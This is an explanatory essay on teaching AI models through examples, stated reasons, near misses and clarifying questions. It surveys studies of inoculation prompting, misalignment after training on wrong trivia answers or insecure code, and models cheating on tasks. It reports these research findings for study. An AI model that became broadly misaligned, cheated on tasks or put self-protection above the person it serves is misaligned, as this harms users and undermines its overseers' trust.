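Inoculation has had better results in more realistic training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic had begun using it for Claude. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has written itself, which seems to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, with an inoculating instruction, on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When they tested the model with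 the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if it had written the trivia answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculating instruction, so their figures don't show how much misalignment the instruction could bring back.

Ariana Azarbal and colleagues use a related method that works in the opposite direction. They collect answers that a model wrote when instructed to behave well, then train the model on those answers paired with an instruction that allows bad behaviour. The model learns to behave well even when its instructions allow it to behave badly.

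### Examples with reasons attached

Inoculation explains an example by changing what the user or developer appears to have asked for. An example can also include its own explanation. Suppose the woman with the community garden fine-tunes a model on the secretary's letters, which refuse every refund without saying why. The model could learn the refund policy, or it could learn to be unhelpful. If each letter added that the garden's grant forbids refunds, the model would be less likely to learn to be unhelpful.

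Dubiński and colleagues tested something like this with the wrong trivia answers. Qwen3-32B wrote the answers under an instruction to get trivia wrong on purpose, as if playing a game. It reasoned in writing before each answer, typically giving the innocent motive that the user wanted a wrong answer. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on these answers with and without the reasoning, keeping the instruction in both cases. Then they asked it general questions under the same instruction, with its own reasoning turned off.

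| Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Answers written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Answers written with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| Answers with the reasoning left in | 3.1% |

The reasons halved the rate, from 6.3% to 3.1%. The bigger fall, from 18.4% to 6.3%, happened without the model seeing any reasons. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the format may have caused it, since the examples kept the empty markers where the reasoning had been. The answers may also have been different, because a model that reasons first can write a different wrong answer. They did only three training runs for each kind of example, and the effect was weaker when they trained Qwen3-32B.

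The reasons in this experiment excused behaviour that would otherwise look bad, such as giving a wrong trivia answer. We can learn little from it about teaching a model to behave well by giving it good examples and the principle behind them. Tan and colleagues cite two results closer to that problem. Adding explanatory labels to text during a model's initial training can improve its alignment later. In a study of cheating on tasks, Azarbal and colleagues found that models cheated more after training on examples from which the researchers had removed the explanatory context.

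## How can an ambiguous example be made precise?

Giving a reason for an example narrows what it can mean, but it may be easier to add a second example or let the system ask a clarifying question. Computer scientists who study teaching have worked out how many examples it takes to determine a rule completely, and the number ranges from one to far too many to be practical.

### How many examples does a rule need?

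Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a measure called the *teaching dimension*. Let C be the set of rules that a learner considers possible. Each rule sorts cases into those that fit and those that don't, and an example is a case with the right answer attached. To teach a rule c, the teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that c agrees with and every other rule in C contradicts somewhere. The teaching dimension is the size of that set for the hardest rule:

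TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest set of examples that only c fits).

The examples have to work for any learner that picks only rules consistent with them. Goldman and Kearns added this condition to stop the teacher and learner from using a code, such as showing the fifth item on a list to mean the fifth rule.

The teaching dimension also applies to rules that give a name instead of a yes or no. If the only candidates are "name the capital" and "name the largest city", the teaching dimension is 1, because the single example Australia → Canberra identifies the first rule and Australia → Sydney identifies the second.

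Suppose the woman with the community garden keeps 30 plants in a greenhouse, and a new volunteer knows that either exactly one of them is poisonous or none is. If the oleander is poisonous, she needs only one example: she can point at it and say so. If none is poisonous, she has to point at all 30 and say "not this one" each time, because after 29 the last plant could still be poisonous. She could instead tell the volunteer, "None of them is poisonous."

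With n plants there are n + 1 rules, and teaching "none" takes n examples. No rule in a set of n + 1 can take more than n examples to teach, since each example in a minimal set eliminates at least one rival. Goldman and Kearns also proved that in a case this extreme, removing a single rule, here "none", brings the teaching dimension down to 1.

A learner who expects help can do much better. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) points out that such a learner can conclude "none" from one negative example, because a helpful teacher would have pointed at a poisonous plant if there were one. As with the thank-you note, this works only if the teacher chose the example to help. If she merely mentioned that the fern is safe, the volunteer would wrongly trust the oleander.

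### Contrasting pairs and near misses

Many requests call for several features at once. Suppose a user wants short letters written to volunteers, and the model tracks six yes-or-no features of a letter. She can give two short letters to volunteers that differ from each other in the other four features, which shows that those four don't matter. Then she adds a long letter to a volunteer and a short letter to the council, both marked as wrong. Each differs from the right letters in only one of the two remaining features, so together they show that both features are required.

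That makes four examples. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the general formula for rules of this kind as min(r + 2, n + 1), where r is the number of relevant features and n is the total number. The result is n + 1 when all, or all but one, of the features are relevant.

The two wrong letters are *near misses*, cases that fail by a small margin. Patrick Winston argued in 1970 that near misses are important in machine learning. Zilles and colleagues show that a learner doesn't strictly need them if it expects the teacher to help. It can assume that the teacher would have varied the length too if length didn't matter, so two right letters are enough, however many features there are.

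People who pick examples without this care often change several features together. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues tested the effect of this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022). Each of their sentences had two features that could decide its label, such as whether the subject was human and whether the place was indoors. A prompt might label "The researcher is in the museum" as X and "The bear is in the meadow" as Y, then ask for the label of a new sentence. When the instruction didn't name the deciding feature, people and most of the models that understood the format scored about 50%, which is chance. The exception was one task that people got right every time, apparently because the word "not" stood out to them.

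When the instruction named the feature, people were almost perfect. The best OpenAI models of the time came close, while the others did poorly. A better pair of examples would also have worked. If the second sentence had been "The bear is in the museum", only the subject would have changed, and the two labels would have shown which feature mattered.

Tamkin and colleagues also found that a model can learn to handle this kind of ambiguity. They fine-tuned an older model on 272 prompts in which both features varied, and it matched or beat the best models on two tasks it hadn't seen. Fine-tuning on prompts in which only one feature varied made no difference.

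### Examples of what not to do

Near misses can be very informative in training. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one version of the Mistral-7B model on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. To choose among the options for a new question, they scored each one as

log P_right(answer) − log P_wrong(answer),

where the two probabilities come from the two versions. Training on right answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Subtracting the second version's score raised it to 81%. At one stage, going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points.

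Plausible wrong answers, such as "salt water" for a question about which substance is a compound, helped most. According to Hamdan and Yuret, training on right answers had barely lowered the probability of such mistakes. The tests were multiple-choice, though, and the second version may have partly learned how test writers word their wrong options. The method is also hard to use for writing text.

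It worked because the formula lowers an option's score when the option resembles a wrong answer. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such step, so it makes any text in the examples more probable. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE".

| Training examples | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
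| Secure code only | 10.0% |
| Insecure code described in prose | 33.3% |
| Insecure code with a warning | 76.7% |
| Insecure code without a warning | 83.3% |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance. The model trained on warnings reproduced the warning every time, so it had learned that the label and the code go together, but not that it should avoid the code. One author ran this test on one small model, and larger models may do better. The larger models in the earlier tests with swapped headings did use the difference between good and bad examples, at least when the examples were in prompts.

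### Saying which features matter

A short note can replace several examples. Without a note, the search for short letters to volunteers took four examples. If the person searching says that exactly two features matter, the two matching letters are enough, because they have only length and addressee in common. If she names those two features, one matching letter is enough to show that the length should be short and the addressee a volunteer. Goldman and Kearns describe work by Jackson and Tomkins in which a teacher can add a little "trusted information" of this kind, such as the number of parts in the rule.

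People often combine words with an example without planning to, by asking for help partway through a task. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that uses both. In one case, someone lays three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". The plates show that they want three of each.

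CLIPS treats the instruction and the actions as two results of the same plan. It imagines a person who has a goal g, works out a joint plan for both parties, carries out their own part (the actions a), and mentions some of the helper's part aloud (the words u). In simplified form, it then infers

P(g | a, u) ∝ P(g) P(a | g) P(u | g).

A language model estimates how likely the words are under each plan. Suppose four goals are equally likely. The words have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 under the four goals, and the actions have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The words alone give the second goal a probability of 40%, and so do the actions alone. Multiplying the two probabilities for each goal gives 0.04, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, so the words and actions together give the second goal a probability of 0.16/0.25 = 64%.

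Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems in a puzzle game with keys, doors and four gems, and on 25 simulated household tasks. The table shows the average probability the system gave to the person's true goal.

| Evidence used | Puzzle game | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 74% | 63% |
| Words only | 55% | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |

People who judged the puzzle problems averaged 67%. CLIPS could also help while the goal was still uncertain. When someone asked it to unlock "the red door" and there were two red doors, it chose the one that led to both of the gems the person might want.

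CLIPS learns only from what the person does, because a helper that also treated its own behaviour as evidence might infer from its own inactivity that the person's plan doesn't require it. Its main limits are that it has to compare every possible goal, which is feasible only in small worlds, and that it can't ask questions.

### Letting the system ask

If the system chooses the cases, the person doesn't need to know which ones would be informative. Suppose she wants letters below a certain length and there are 1,000 possible cutoffs. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses a problem like this to compare three ways of learning. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above. A learner who asks about the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, and so needs about 10 questions. A learner given random examples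 would need hundreds, because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

A user can teach an AI how long a letter may be by choosing two examples, one just under the cutoff and one just over it. This is the fastest method, but only if she already knows the cutoff. If she has never thought about it, she can't choose those two letters, but she can probably say whether each of ten letters is too long.

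*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to have a language model ask people about their preferences. GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, when it is acceptable to steal bread, or what counts as a valid email address. It asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for them to judge, and then predicted their answers to new cases. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for the articles, labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants.

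Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in every setting, although the difference on the moral questions could be due to chance. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

More recent work focuses on when to ask and what to ask about. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked 43% of the way through the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 50% of the way through, when a wrong guess could already have spoiled much of the work. Newer models may behave differently.

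Telling a model to ask doesn't fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such a prompt either asked about every request or asked vague questions. They instead trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the request really was ambiguous. The other measures how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(right answer | request and reply) − log P(right answer | request alone).

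The second reward is zero for a question that only makes the model look attentive, because the reply doesn't make the right answer more likely.

A relevant question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed information from descriptions of software faults and let various models ask questions before a coding agent started work. Another model played the user and answered from the full description. The table gives the results for 250 faults.

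| Who asked | Average number of questions | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the full description | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI fixed only about three more faults than GPT-5, so the more useful result is that it needed 41% fewer questions. Its training rewarded questions about the information that mattered most to the coding agent, and questions that a user could plausibly answer. Users can easily share an error trace, for example, but few could explain the order in which a program's internal components run. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the faults, hardly more than with no questions.

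### What questions cost the user

In a test with 20 people, *ProCompNav* (2026) compared question formats for a system that must find one particular object when the request fits several. People took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.3 seconds to answer an open one, and all 20 preferred yes-or-no questions. Real users also answer more briefly than simulated ones. About 89% of the Korean answers to open questions had three words or fewer.

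An open question is therefore worth the time only if it narrows the candidates as much as about 3.4 yes-or-no questions would. Since each yes or no can at best halve the candidates, the open answer would have to narrow about 11 equally likely candidates down to one. That is possible if the user names the thing they want, but less likely if they reply "the nice one". In a second test, 14 of the 20 preferred to get their questions in one batch rather than one at a time.

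Clarifying questions also have a drawback that users may not notice. *Is That Clear?* tested whether people check an answer more or less carefully after a model has asked them questions. It gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which each broke one of the requirements.

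| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The gap between correct and faulty answers is about the same in both columns (22 and 24 points), so the questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling the two apart. People were more willing to accept both kinds, including faulty answers they should have rejected. The answers also reflected what people had just said, so part of the effect may come from a better fit rather than from the questions themselves.

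The most worrying result is that people accepted 60% of the answers with a mistake in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. For example, if the assistant had asked whether someone wanted to install a lock themselves, a mistake elsewhere would be suggesting one that would arrive after their deadline. After answering a question about installation, people may feel that the assistant has dealt with installation. A system that asks questions should probably also show how its answer meets each requirement.

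### Cases the user hasn't thought of

People asked about their preferences may not know them. One participant in the email test wrote that an address should end in ".com" or ".co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". On average, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs people wrote about email addresses than with no information, though Li and colleagues say this could be noise. The only method that clearly helped with this task was showing people made-up addresses and asking whether each was valid.

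A made-up case can test parts of a rule that neither the description nor the examples cover. In the garden example, the model could ask her whether a letter that thanks a volunteer and also asks for a donation counts as a thank-you note. Her answer gives the model a new example and may lead her to rewrite the description.

*Co-DETECT* (2025) applies this to written rules for labelling text. It finds groups of difficult cases, describes each group, and lets an expert revise the rules before a model labels the texts again. One round of revision raised the score for positive emotions from 0.03 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scores for negative emotions and hate speech rose by only 0.02 and 0.04. All three scores remained low, so finding the difficult cases was far from enough. People checked 41 of the cases and found that the system's descriptions fitted 33.

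Difficult cases can also come from rules that conflict. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures how ambiguous a set of policies is by giving GPT-5 two policies at a time and asking it to invent cases that obey one and break the other. Language models playing people with opposing interests then judge the cases. Their judgments can show a policy's author which cases to think about, though they can't replace those of the people the policy affects.

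### Rules and cases in published specifications

AI developers face the same problem on a much larger scale when they write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both combine general principles with specific cases, though in different proportions.

The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, often followed a principle with a short conversation and two possible replies, one good and one bad. Some of these conversations came in contrasting pairs. In one, a user wants tips for getting away with shoplifting, and the good reply is a refusal. In the next, the user owns a shop and wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the good reply lists some. A model that refuses whenever someone mentions shoplifting would get the second case wrong.

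The principle is meant to cover requests that nobody listed, and the cases show what its general terms include and exclude. A model that read "Don't help people break the law" broadly enough could refuse to answer the shopkeeper's question. But without the principle, the two conversations would give a model no guidance on tax fraud.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and removed much of its detailed guidance on style. The revised version treats a person's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what they value. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment for situations the instructions don't cover.

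Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation and uses fewer worked cases, but some of its cases also show both sides of a boundary. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the argument changed, so rewriting it would be too liberal. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a person who says they want to kill their sister with it.

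Anthropic explains the rules in Claude's constitution partly to control what a model learns from them. It gives the example of training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that wouldn't serve the person. Claude might learn to give that advice, but it might also conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping the person.
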